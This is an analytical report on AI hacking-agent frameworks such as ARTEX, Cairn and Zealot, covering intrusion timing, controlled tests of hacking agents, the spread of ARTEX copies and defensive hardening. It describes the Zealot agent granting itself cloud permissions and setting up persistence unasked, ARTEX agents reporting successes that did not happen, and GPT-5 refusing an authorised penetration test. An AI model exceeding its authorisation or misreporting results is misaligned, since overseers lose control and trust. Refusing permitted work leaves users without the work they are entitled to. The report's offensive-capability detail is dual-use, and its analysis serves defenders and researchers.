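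Speed doesn't show that a model was choosing the commands either. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* examines the ConnectWise attack and finds the company's data consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. But Huntress describes the activity it saw as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", which would also fit an attack without an agent.

Peak rates are even less informative. Storm-0940's password spraying peaked at 2,900 failed logins a minute. Greig reports more than 111,000 failures on October 11 alone, an average of about 77 a minute.

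### Under three hours to privileged access

Microsoft also reported that several of Storm-0940's attacks with ARTEX took under three hours. According to IntelFusions, this time runs from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access to its cloud infrastructure. It includes the search for a way in, which the internet provider's timeline leaves out.

The FBI's alert contains the same three-hour figure, but it almost certainly comes from Microsoft's measurement. The FBI cites one source for both the three hours and the 2,250 ConnectWise tenants, and Microsoft had published both numbers three weeks earlier. News stories that credit the three hours to the FBI are therefore repeating Microsoft's finding.

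Microsoft's figure describes some of the group's successes, and most of its attempts failed. A group might target 100 organisations, get privileged access at 20, and need less than three hours at five of those. A report could then truthfully say that several intrusions took under three hours, even though most successes took longer and most attempts failed. Defenders can use the figure to judge how little time they might have, but not to estimate how long an attack usually takes.

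It is also unclear whether the fast cases include ConnectWise customers. If they do, the group may have started with stolen credentials for an application that the customers had already approved. The three hours would then not include the theft of those credentials, which was probably the hardest part.

### Why the times cannot be ranked

The table sets these figures beside the six-hour credential theft that Google reported in September.

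| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 minutes (internet provider) | First recovered command on a server | First queries of subscriber records | Finding the weakness, getting in, and most of the data collection |
| 13 minutes (internet provider) | First recovered command on a server | Web shells on three more servers | Finding the weakness and getting in |
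| A few hours (internet provider) | First recovered contact with the attacker's console | Containment | Any preparation |
| More than 270 commands in an hour (Huntress) | Start of the hour counted | End of that hour | The rest of the intrusion, and whether the commands achieved anything |
| Under 3 hours (Storm-0940) | First targeting of the organisation | Privileged access to its cloud infrastructure | Earlier preparation, later theft, slower successes and all failures |
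| Under 6 hours (Google's case) | Planning and building the framework, according to press accounts | Thousands of credentials collected | Writing the playbooks, and probably the first break-in |

The table gives a much shorter time for the internet provider's intruder than for Storm-0940, but the two aren't directly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. Microsoft's time for Storm-0940 includes the search for a way in, while the other time starts at the first command on a server. If an intruder spent two hours looking for a way into a company and then ten minutes inside gaining privileged access, the intrusion would take two hours and ten minutes by Microsoft's measure and ten minutes by the other.

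In Amazon's account of Cairn at an East Asian university, the agents took about 11 minutes to get in through one program, after spending about 22 hours on other routes that failed. A headline could accurately give the time as 11 minutes or as more than 22 hours, depending on whether it counted the failed attempts.

The end points differ just as much. One intruder had started to read a database, another had gained control of a cloud account, and a third had collected credentials from many organisations. The six-hour operation had many victims, so it may have taken less time per victim than the other two.

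This also limits any comparison with people. A fair comparison would time human intruders and agents at similar organisations between the same two events, such as the first command on one server and the first command on another, and would include slow and failed attempts. Microsoft's cases have no such comparison group. The closest match is CrowdStrike's commands per hour, which measures activity rather than progress.

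### Why parallel work matters as much as quick steps

The intruder at the internet provider collected data, spread to other servers and set up the relay at overlapping times. This can shorten an intrusion even if no single step becomes faster. If three jobs take 20 minutes each, doing them one after another takes an hour. Running all three at once takes 20 minutes, which is less than the 30 minutes needed to do them in sequence at twice the speed.

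Working in parallel saves time only on jobs that don't depend on one another. The intruder couldn't query the database before finding out how to log in to it, so parallel work probably saved little time in the first seven minutes. It could save much more once the intruder had several servers and a working password.

Overlapping jobs also make containment harder. At the provider, the queries were already under way by other means when the outside connections failed. The failure would have been a serious setback for an intruder who planned to set up remote control before looking for data. A defender who blocks one connection or cleans one server may leave the rest of the operation running, and has to find all of it while it is still growing.

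The effect is larger across many victims. One person breaching ten organisations in turn, at three hours each, would need 30 hours. Ten sets of agents working in parallel would need three hours, even if each was no faster than the person. Trent describes VAPOR PANDA's campaign as one operator directing parallel attacks on more than 200 organisations.

Agents can also work without breaks. Microsoft points out that they can work through nights, weekends and holidays, when many security teams have fewer people on duty. Some of the Cairn operations that Unit 42 studied lasted more than 50 hours. A person working eight-hour days would need more than six days to work that long, so an agent that is no faster than a person at each step can still finish days earlier.

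Human operators still limit how fast intrusions can run. An operator who makes the main decisions, as VAPOR PANDA's did, will sometimes keep agents waiting if dozens of intrusions are running at once. Leaving more decisions to the agents avoids the delay, but gives the operator less chance to stop them when they waste hours on a hopeless approach or act conspicuously enough to alert the victim.

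## What controlled tests of hacking agents show

Investigators reconstructing a real intrusion often can't tell which model chose the steps, how much the operator did or how many other attacks failed. Researchers running a controlled test know all of this because they start the agents themselves. They can also run a second model against the same network to see how much the model matters. But somebody built the target for the test or agreed to the attack, and usually nobody is trying to remove the agents from the network.

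Three tests used very different targets. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, ran attacks on a simulated company, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had agents and professionals test a university's live network. Unit 42 built a team of agents called Zealot and tried it in a cloud environment.

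| | AI Security Institute | Lin and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Simulated company network | University network of about 8,000 machines | Cloud environment with planted weaknesses |
| What people did | Set the goal | Set the task, watched, and could stop the agents | Set the goal and broke the agents out of loops |
| Measure of success | Administrator control of the research systems | Points for valid weaknesses | Data copied out of a database |
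| Result | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra), 11 of 11 completed runs (GPT-6 Astra) | Second and seventh place for two versions of ARTEMIS | Success, with no rate given |
| Cost | Median of $168 and $429 per run | $59 and $18 an hour | Not given |

### A hardened network that nobody was watching

The simulated company, Zero Energy, does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build its network, which has separate corporate, management and research sections. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. In earlier simulations, the Institute had left a weak route for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy.

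The models received a goal and no further help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

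Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would manage such a streak only about once in 20 tries. But all 12 runs were against the same network, so they give little evidence of how many other networks the model could beat. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model had more mixed results on real software and hardware, solving 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones.

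Several conditions at Zero Energy helped the attacker. The Institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same model. A set-up error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outer machines. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after getting in. The result is much better evidence about the later stages of an intrusion than about first access.

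The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alerts. In a 15-hour run, a security team would have had plenty of time to notice the experiments on its servers. The Institute had also turned off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation.

Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was small, with no cloud services, real employees or forgotten old systems. Agents in real intrusions have often got in through such things, including reused passwords and neglected servers. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the Institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". More money, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve it.

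The number of tokens this test needed would not deter a serious intruder, since real attackers are clearly willing to use more. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, while VAPOR PANDA's planning agents read about 19 times as many in one intrusion, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

The Institute was most struck that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Investigators of real intrusions have mostly found familiar techniques, which Zero Energy suggests is due to the models and targets attackers currently choose. With a stronger model and a target with no easy way in, agents can do original security research.

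### Agents against professional testers

ARTEMIS, which is unrelated to ARTEX, has a supervisor that creates sub-agents as needed and a module that checks their findings. Lin and colleagues compared it with six existing agents and ten professionals, whom they paid $2,000 each. All worked on a computer science network with the permissions of an ordinary student. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten, to match the time they had asked of the professionals.

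Each valid weakness earned points for technical complexity plus a bonus for severity, from 1 for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one:

total score = sum over all findings of (technical complexity + severity weight)

The scoring deliberately rewarded difficult attacks. An intruder has no reason to prefer them, so the ranking measures skill better than it measures danger.

The best version of ARTEMIS used several models as supervisor and came second, with nine valid findings out of 11. The winning professional submitted 13, all valid. A version that used only GPT-5 came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. The second-place version cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 the researchers give for a professional. The $18 an hour that the study's summary mentions near the second-place result was the cost of a different version.

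ARTEMIS's main advantage was following several leads at once, using up to eight sub-agents in parallel. One professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent as soon as a scan turned up something interesting. It also got into an old server that would not open in the professionals' web browsers.

The agent was worse at judging what it had found. It once reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical displays and missed a critical weakness that 80% of the professionals found using one.

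The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. It mostly had trouble noticing where to look. A human operator can tell an agent where to look, as VAPOR PANDA's did, so a test of agents working alone may understate how much they can help an experienced intruder.

The university's defences were also weaker than usual, because its IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The test included only ten professionals and very few runs by the agents, so a little luck could have changed the ranking.

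These results are out of date, because the models in ARTEMIS are from 2025 and progress since then has been fast. ARTEMIS running GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and Anthropic later reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company, in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding every time on a much better protected network.

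ARTEMIS is therefore a low estimate of what agents can find today. Its comparison with people is harder to update because the Institute's test had no human attackers. Thesis9 points out that the Zero Energy network took five months to build. Some coverage mistakenly presented those five months as the time people had needed to do what the model did in five hours.

### Zealot in the cloud

Unit 42 built Zealot after Anthropic reported in November 2025 that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work in an espionage campaign. In Zealot, a supervisor agent directs three specialist agents, one each for infrastructure, web applications and cloud services. Unit 42 put Zealot in an isolated part of Google's cloud, planted several weaknesses there, and told it to take data from a database, but not how to do it.

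Zealot found a connected network, broke into a web application on it and used the application's cloud credentials to reach the database. When the cloud service denied it access, Zealot gave itself the permission it needed and copied the data out. It also set up a way to return to a compromised machine without being asked to. Unit 42 treats this as a sign of creativity, but keeping access is a standard stage of an intrusion, and a model could have learned it from the many public reports that describe it.

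The agents still needed a person to intervene. The infrastructure agent often spent a long time examining an address that a human observer could immediately see was irrelevant. An operator running many attacks at once couldn't step in each time.

Zealot shows that agents can connect several known weaknesses into a complete theft. Unit 42's conclusion that AI-driven cloud attacks have reached "functional maturity" is too strong, because the weaknesses were planted, people stepped in during the attack, and Unit 42 gave no count of failed runs. Unit 42 also did not name the models, so other researchers can't easily check how much the result depends on them.

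### What a framework adds to a model

None of these tests used ARTEX, Cairn or PentAGI. A closer equivalent is *PentestGPT v2*, a new version of the tool that once needed a person to enter every command. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares it with four other systems over 10,620 runs. The runs cost about $2,760 in total, or 26 cents each, so researchers can afford to repeat tests enough times to tell a real difference from luck.

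But the targets were much smaller than a company's network, and some were practice machines from public training sites. People publish solutions to these machines, and agents can find those solutions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents retrieved such solutions during its tests. Zero Energy was a better test in this respect because it was new and had no internet connection.

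Five entrants in the ARTEMIS study used GPT-5 in different frameworks, which allows the frameworks to be compared. The model came seventh in ARTEMIS, 11th in OpenAI's Codex and 15th in a simpler framework called CyAgent. It found nothing in the other two because it refused the task in MAPTA and stalled during early reconnaissance in Incalmo. On Cybench's short puzzles, ARTEMIS was hardly better than CyAgent, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance. Frameworks seem to help most with long tasks on large networks, which are what ARTEX's planner and shared graph are for.

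*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, found a larger effect. Booz Allen first tested 18 models without any framework on a company-style network. Only Claude Mythos took control of the network without a stolen password, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack framework and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, writes that it matched Mythos, but Booz Allen's wording is less exact. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it benefits from a frightening result.

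Booz Allen tested some of the cheaper models that most attackers use. On its own, DeepSeek V4 Flash got into the test network but no further. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached other machines, and GLM 5.2 gained full control, but only when it started with a stolen password. The Chinese-speaking attackers who used Cairn relied on these three models and still got into or took data from about half of their known targets. The framework probably helped, but many of their targets may also have been easier than Booz Allen's network. Booz Allen has not measured how far Chinese models can go with a good framework.

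The models available to attackers are also improving. In its October update, Booz Allen (2026) ranked GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can run on their own computer, seventh out of 30 models. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in September and 86 for the best American one.

In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it later measured a smaller gap. If that pace held, attackers could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. The Institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether downloadable models will match the best models' most recent jumps in ability.

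### When somebody defends the network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent against several simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending. Without defenders, the attacker took everything on a network of six machines and on another of 30, but it took nothing on either against the most effective arrangement of defenders. On a military-style network, defenders reduced its total from all 16 machines to none.

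A simulated company was harder to protect. There the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of a system. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results probably overstate how well a real company would do. In one setup, the defending agent had administrator control of every machine, which a company might hesitate to allow on systems its staff depend on. The attacks on the six- and 30-machine networks also ended after an hour, while some real Cairn operations lasted more than 50 hours. Several of the researchers work for companies that supplied the software or the networks. Even so, in most of these trials the same attacker did far worse on the same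 machines when they were defended, so a perfect score on an undefended network doesn't predict how an attacker would do on a defended one.

### Why an agent that fails tests can still be dangerous

Testing an agent against one chosen target can understate the threat, because attackers can try many targets and give up on the ones that resist. Suppose an agent can break into only one network in 20. It would almost certainly fail a test on a single hardened network, and the researchers might reasonably call it weak. But a criminal who used it against 200 companies would expect to get into ten.

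A test's goal also differs from a real attacker's. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tests for setting fixed goals in simplified or narrow settings, and proposes counting the genuine weaknesses an agent finds in a complex target. At Zero Energy, a model that copied every research file but never gained control of the administrator's account would have failed, even though the files would have satisfied a thief.

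## How ARTEX spread after its author withdrew it

On October 8, 2026, the developer known as Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub, a day after CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean attacks. In the seven weeks after the withdrawal, about nine times as many ARTEX consoles appeared on the internet as in the ten weeks before it. The withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but it is much harder to tell whether it slowed the spread, sped it up or made no difference.

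### The withdrawal and the copies

Autumn-27 gave misuse as the reason for withdrawing ARTEX. In a statement Cox quotes, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and called malicious use of the tool "entirely counter to my original intent". The published accounts of the South Korean, VAPOR PANDA and ConnectWise attacks do not implicate the developer.

The statement also said that ARTEX would become closed source and that its updates would end. YAC News points out that these two plans suggest different things. A developer who closes the source may keep working on the program privately, while one who ends updates has presumably stopped. GitHub shows visitors the same "not found" page whether an owner has deleted a project or only hidden it, so the page can't show whether work on ARTEX has continued.

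Either way, the decision applied only to Autumn-27's own copy. ARTEX came with the AGPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone copy, change and republish the code as long as they share their source code on the same terms. An author can't take that permission back from people who already have the program. GitHub lets any user fork a public project with one click, and the forks stay online when the original disappears.

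An English translation appeared on GitHub the day its author withdrew ARTEX. By November 24 the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, roughly ten times as many as the original had, and more than 6,900 forks, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The maintainer of another fork promises to keep developing Autumn-27's code, so ARTEX may continue to improve without its author. Cox spoke to several people who were offering the program for anyone to download.

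Some forks of ARTEX have new names, such as ScopeWeaver and AntiFox, and others have harmless-looking page titles. They behave enough like the original for defenders to look for them in similar ways.

The FBI and Google both mention a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller. It may be the closed-source version Autumn-27 announced, but someone else could also be selling it, because the AGPL lets anyone charge for copies if they give buyers the source code.

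### ThreatBook's decision

ThreatBook made a similar decision in late November about CyberStrikeAI, a framework it had acquired in late September. It permanently removed the open-source version from GitHub and similar sites because attackers were abusing it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

The project's page had a warning to test only systems that users owned or had permission to test. Neither that warning nor Autumn-27's statement of intent could prevent misuse.

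As a security company with customers and a reputation to protect, ThreatBook had more to lose from the abuse than an anonymous developer, but it could not control the existing copies any better. CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before the removal, and independent forks are still available. ThreatBook advised users to question whether these forks are safe and reliable.

### Counting consoles by their icon

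ARTEX's operators direct it from a web console that they have to host themselves. If they leave the console open to the internet, a company that scans the internet can find it.

Researchers recognise an ARTEX console by its favicon, the small picture that a browser shows on a page's tab. A scanner visits a very large number of internet addresses, saves what each one sends back, and calculates a short code, called a hash, from each favicon file. Identical files always produce the same hash, so researchers can search the saved results for every address whose favicon hash matches that of ARTEX.

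Searching by icon works well for ARTEX because every known build, including the English translation, ScopeWeaver and ARTEX PRO, comes with the same one. A search for "ARTEX" in page titles would miss the forks that use another title. A search limited to ARTEX's default port, the numbered channel its console normally uses, would have missed about a quarter of the consoles.

The security company Intezer used this method on scans that another company, Validin, made between June 1 and November 24. Intezer found ARTEX consoles at 8,427 addresses, 7,596 (90%) of which first appeared after the withdrawal. From October 8 to November 24, an average of about 1,130 new addresses appeared each week. The Hacker News gives a range of 900 to 1,300 for individual weeks.

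The other 831 addresses appeared in the ten and a half weeks between ARTEX's release and its withdrawal, an average of about 79 a week.

Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. This median understates how long they lasted, because Intezer could follow a console that appeared on November 20 for only four days. At least 30 days of activity was recorded for 1,458 consoles, or 17% of those found, but only consoles that appeared by October 25 could have reached 30 days before the data ended. If new consoles appeared at an even pace after the withdrawal, about 3,600 had appeared by then, and around 40% of those lasted a month.

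There seem to be many brief ARTEX installations and a sizeable group of lasting ones. Some operators may rent a server for a single job. Others may notice that their console is public and block public access, so ARTEX could still be running after the console disappears from the count.

### Running totals and snapshots

In early November, press reports gave much smaller numbers. Poireault (2026), in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, reports that Censys, another company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX console. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives "over 1,400" in its summary and "around 1,500" in its opening sentence, but both round the same Censys figure. The headline is misleading because an exposed console is an installation that somebody has set up, and finding one doesn't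 give a visitor a copy of the program.

Intezer counted 8,427 addresses where a console appeared at any point in almost six months, including those that had long since gone offline. Censys counted the 1,465 consoles it could reach at about one time. The two figures can therefore both be correct despite the large difference.

| Who counted | Software | What the number covers | Date in 2026 | Number |
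|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intezer | ARTEX | Every address seen | June 1 to November 24 | 8,427 |
| Intezer | ARTEX | Addresses online in one week | Final week of that period | About 4,200 |
| Censys | ARTEX | Machines in a snapshot | Published November 5 | 1,465 |
| Censys | ARTEX | The same, without two blocks of identical hosting | Published November 5 | About 815 |
| Cisco Talos | PentAGI | Installations in a snapshot | Published November 13 | More than 700 |

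Intezer's figure of about 4,200 for the final week is the most comparable to Censys's snapshot of 1,465, but it is almost three times as high. A week-long count also picks up consoles that were online for only a day or two. Growth explains part of the difference, since about 3,000 new addresses would have appeared between November 5 and November 24 at the average rate. That would bring Censys's count to about 4,500 if no consoles had gone offline, but many probably had, because half of them last eight days or less. Intezer's source probably also found consoles that Censys's scans missed.

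The distinction also matters when comparing frameworks. In the two November snapshots, ARTEX is about twice as common as PentAGI, and barely ahead without the two blocks of identical hosting. Comparing Intezer's 8,427 with Cisco Talos's 700 makes it look 12 times as common. Even the snapshot comparison is rough, because Talos searched for PentAGI by page title.

Intezer also used icons to count several frameworks' exposed consoles over the same months, and found far more for ARTEX than for the others. The running total somewhat exaggerates ARTEX's lead, because some PentAGI and Cairn consoles were online before June 1, when ARTEX didn't exist yet, and any that had gone offline by then weren't counted. ARTEX probably still had the most exposed consoles by late November.

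### What the consoles reveal about their users

None of these figures is a count of criminals. Intezer counted addresses, so an operator who moved to a new server every week after the withdrawal would appear about seven times. Many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. The two blocks of identical hosting in Censys's snapshot contained about 650 machines, 44% of the total, and their uniformity suggests that a few people or companies set them all up.

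The counts also leave out consoles that operators keep private. ARTEX doesn't need a public console, so Censys thinks the true number of installations is probably higher than its figure. Careful operators are the most likely to be missing. The first two problems make the number of attackers look too high and hidden consoles make it look too low, but nobody knows the size of either error.

Censys warned that not all of the exposed installations are malicious. TechRadar reports that warning, but its opening sentence still calls them "malicious". Other software found on the same machines is a better clue, and Censys found that 155 of the 1,465 (10.6%) also had at least one other program that it classes as a threat, such as Cobalt Strike or VShell.

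That percentage isn't a reliable estimate of the criminal share either. Authorised testers use Cobalt Strike too, and Censys's list of threats includes Autumn-27's scanning platform, ScopeSentry. But a criminal may run only ARTEX on one server and keep everything else on another. Censys has stronger evidence for 32 machines whose public folders contained tools for different stages of an attack. One operator had exposed an entire home directory, including a history of typed commands, which may help an investigator tell a paid test from a break-in.

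Seventy of the machines also ran CyberStrikeAI, so adding the frameworks' counts together would count some operators more than once. On November 4, for example, India's computer emergency response team warned that a group it calls Crafty Falcon had attacked financial and cryptocurrency companies with ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. Losing access to one framework would be a fairly small setback for operators like these.

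Another 43 machines had software for passing requests to language models or reselling access to them. Some of their operators may be supplying models to other attackers, so a single console may have more than one user.

Among consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. These figures show which version was installed but are weaker evidence of who installed it, since a Russian speaker might well choose the English one. If 19% of all the consoles were in English, that would be about 1,600, while the English translation had more than 6,900 forks. Most people who forked it apparently never ran it on a public server.

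Even a criminal's console may not be doing much harm. Poireault also reports that the security company Check Point studied ARTEX control panels and found agents running large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars. But the agents still failed, and sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened.

### A copy with a backdoor

Some people who installed ARTEX gave a stranger control of their computer, because a ready-made package of the program on Docker Hub, a site where developers share software in containers, contained a hidden backdoor. YAC News takes its account from a note that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published on November 6. The note relies on an independent researcher who had reported the backdoor to The Hacker News.

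The package had about 9,000 downloads, and 62 internet-facing installations were running it between November 2 and 4. The number of affected users is probably between those two figures. One person may download a package several times, and automated systems download packages too, while the count of 62 excludes private installations.

The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If anyone had, the first victims would have been the people running ARTEX, including authorised testers. A tester's installation can contain a client's passwords, a list of the client's weak points and a working route into its network, so an outsider who controlled the machine could use them to attack the client.

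A backdoor could also mislead investigators. If an attack came from a backdoored installation, they would have to consider whether its operator or the person behind the backdoor was responsible.

The withdrawal may have made tampering harder to detect. While Autumn-27's version was online, a cautious user could download it directly or compare another copy with it. Since October 8, new users have had to choose among copies from people they don't know. The risk applies to criminals as well as testers and might deter a few, but the growth in consoles suggests that it hasn't deterred most.

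### Did the withdrawal fail?

The number of new ARTEX consoles was much higher after October 8. The Hacker News writes that removing the code was supposed to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened", which is true in this sense. But the increase doesn't show that the withdrawal caused it, or that the withdrawal had no effect.

The number of consoles was already growing fast before the withdrawal. In August, fewer than 10 new ones appeared each week, which accounts for at most about 50 of the 831 early addresses. The other 780 or so must have appeared between the start of September and October 8, while the original was still on GitHub. That is an average of more than 140 a week, about 15 times the August rate. After the withdrawal, the weekly average rose roughly another eightfold. Someone who had seen only the figures up to October 8 might have predicted a large increase even without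 the withdrawal.

Publicity may also have helped ARTEX spread. CrowdStrike's report and the withdrawal came a day apart, so weekly figures can't separate their effects. Over the next five weeks, Microsoft, Google and the FBI published their own findings and warnings. Each publication informed defenders about ARTEX but also alerted potential users to a free program that had helped people break into banks and governments.

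The effect of that publicity is clearest in the number of people who copied the code. On November 20, a week after the FBI's alert, somebody forked the English translation about every two minutes. At that pace it would have gained 720 forks in a day, more than a tenth of its total. Yet no more than about 1,300 new consoles appeared in any week after the withdrawal. Forking a project takes one click, but running ARTEX requires a server and usually a paid account with a model provider. Much of the late attention probably came from curious people and defenders who wanted to study the code.

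The withdrawal itself may have encouraged some of the growth. News that a program is disappearing gives people a reason to save a copy, and it may have prompted the translator to publish the English version on the same day. But the translation can't explain most of the increase, because about four-fifths of the consoles were in other languages.

Other frameworks were spreading too, although their owners hadn't withdrawn them. The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said in late November that the number of AI agents accessible from the internet had "almost doubled" since October. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes explosive growth in successful attacks by agents in recent weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz and refer to GTIG as internal partners, so their account isn't independent of Google's. Both statements cover far more than ARTEX and are consistent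 with rising interest in the entire class of software.

The available counts don't show whether the withdrawal reduced the number of new consoles, because that depends on how many would have appeared if Autumn-27 had left the code online. If 1,500 a week would have appeared, the withdrawal prevented about a quarter of them, but if the figure was 1,000, it led to slightly more.

By October 8, ARTEX had been public for more than ten weeks, and hundreds of people had installed it. Withdrawing it in early August would have left far fewer copies in circulation, though one person with a copy could still have spread it by republishing it.

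CyberStrikeAI may be a cleaner test of the effect of removal, because attackers had been using it for some time before ThreatBook removed it, and the removal didn't come the day after the first major report of abuse. Researchers could identify its consoles by their icon, count them for several weeks before and after the removal, and compare the trend with PentAGI's, which is still available. Intezer's data ends on November 24, too early to show any effect.

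## The remediation guidance from Mandiant and Google

Nobody can recall the copies of ARTEX already in circulation, so defenders have to make their own systems harder to break into. Google describes its October report as "remediation guidance against a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". In incident response, remediation means removing an intruder and fixing the weaknesses that let them in.

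Mandiant also has a more general guide to hardening, which means changing a system in advance to make attacks less likely to succeed. The guide covers destructive attacks, such as those that wipe a victim's machines. Mandiant first published it in January 2022, as the crisis in Ukraine escalated, and updated it in March 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google refreshes destructive attack guidance for cloud control planes*. The update came out four months before ARTEX. The measures credited to Mandiant below come from this guide or from *M-Trends 2026*, and do not summarize the October report. They still apply to agents because, as CISA points out, the frameworks target the same weaknesses that intruders used before.

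### Internet-facing systems

Limiting what outsiders can reach is the earliest chance to stop an intrusion. Mandiant's guide covers hardening internet-facing systems, and Mandiant calls hardening devices at the edge and core of a network "critical" in *M-Trends*. These measures leave attackers less to find during reconnaissance and can block initial access.

Florian Roth of Nextron Systems goes further and argues for "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of capabilities people need for their jobs. Zorz reports that Roth expects agents to read even archived versions of a company's website and the change history of its published code.

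Systems that stay online need quick updates. Google reported in November that attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the attacks that needed no human input to one framework, so such attacks have been observed but are not necessarily common.

Suppose a company installs an update 30 days after its release. The company is exposed for ten days if a specialist needs 20 days to turn the patch into a working attack, and for 29 days if an agent can do it in one. Updating within a week would protect the company from the specialist but still leave it exposed to the agent for up to six days. Switching off a system that nobody needs removes the exposure in both cases.

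Removal can also protect against flaws that have no patch yet. The university that Cairn's agents broke into through a medical imaging program could not have installed a fix, because nobody had reported the flaw. It could perhaps have made the program available only from inside its own network.

### Logins and passwords

Mandiant's guide recommends multifactor authentication that resists phishing, preferably the FIDO2 standard, according to daily.dev's short summary, *Proactive preparation and hardening against destructive attacks*. Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. With FIDO2, a physical key or the user's own device proves its identity to the genuine website, so the user has no code to type into a fake page.

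This blocks initial access with leaked or guessed passwords. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd describes the attackers as "logging in, not breaking in", because many of them used access that the victim had already granted to someone. Agents make each leaked password more dangerous because they can try it on every login page they find, without a person's limits on time and patience.

Locking accounts after several wrong guesses, a much older protection, was enough to make Storm-0940's password spraying almost useless.

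A second factor designed for people doesn't protect programs, though, so programs need different protections. For example, no employee could have touched a security key for the ConnectWise backup application.

### Secrets in code and cloud services

Programs identify themselves with keys, tokens and stored passwords, which security teams call secrets. An organisation can remove secrets from files that outsiders might read, replace old ones and limit what each can do. These steps can prevent an intruder from getting in, or keep one who has found a secret from gaining administrator powers.

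Two cases directly support this measure. The FBI reports that intruders forged an administrator's login token using authentication keys that nobody had replaced. In the other case, agents used exposed cloud credentials to alter an organisation's system for distributing its iPhone apps. An intruder with that access could reach everyone who installs the apps.

Agents also make it faster to find out what a stolen secret can be used for. The FBI observed checks on cloud credentials that took less than a second each. At that speed, an agent can test 500 old keys in under ten minutes, while a person might test only the most promising few.

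After an organisation deletes a password from a file, earlier versions of the file may still contain it. Roth's warning about code histories therefore means that the organisation also has to change the password, so that the old copies stop working.

The 2026 edition of Mandiant's guide adds a section on Kubernetes, which manages programs running in containers across many machines, and on CI/CD pipelines, which build, test and install software automatically. TechInformed says the section is a way to prevent destructive actions. Securing pipelines can also help prevent theft, because they usually hold the secrets they need to install programs elsewhere.

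The news site SecurityBrief reports that attackers stole source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI, then tried to extort money from it. The stolen secrets would have been unsafe to use again even if the company had paid.

### Administrator powers

Mandiant advises organisations to prioritise identity services, which control who can log in to what, because ransomware groups now attack them systematically. Its hardening guide also covers Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used directory of accounts and machines, and the backups of the servers that run it. A backup can contain enough information for an attacker to take over the whole network, so it needs as much protection as the server itself.

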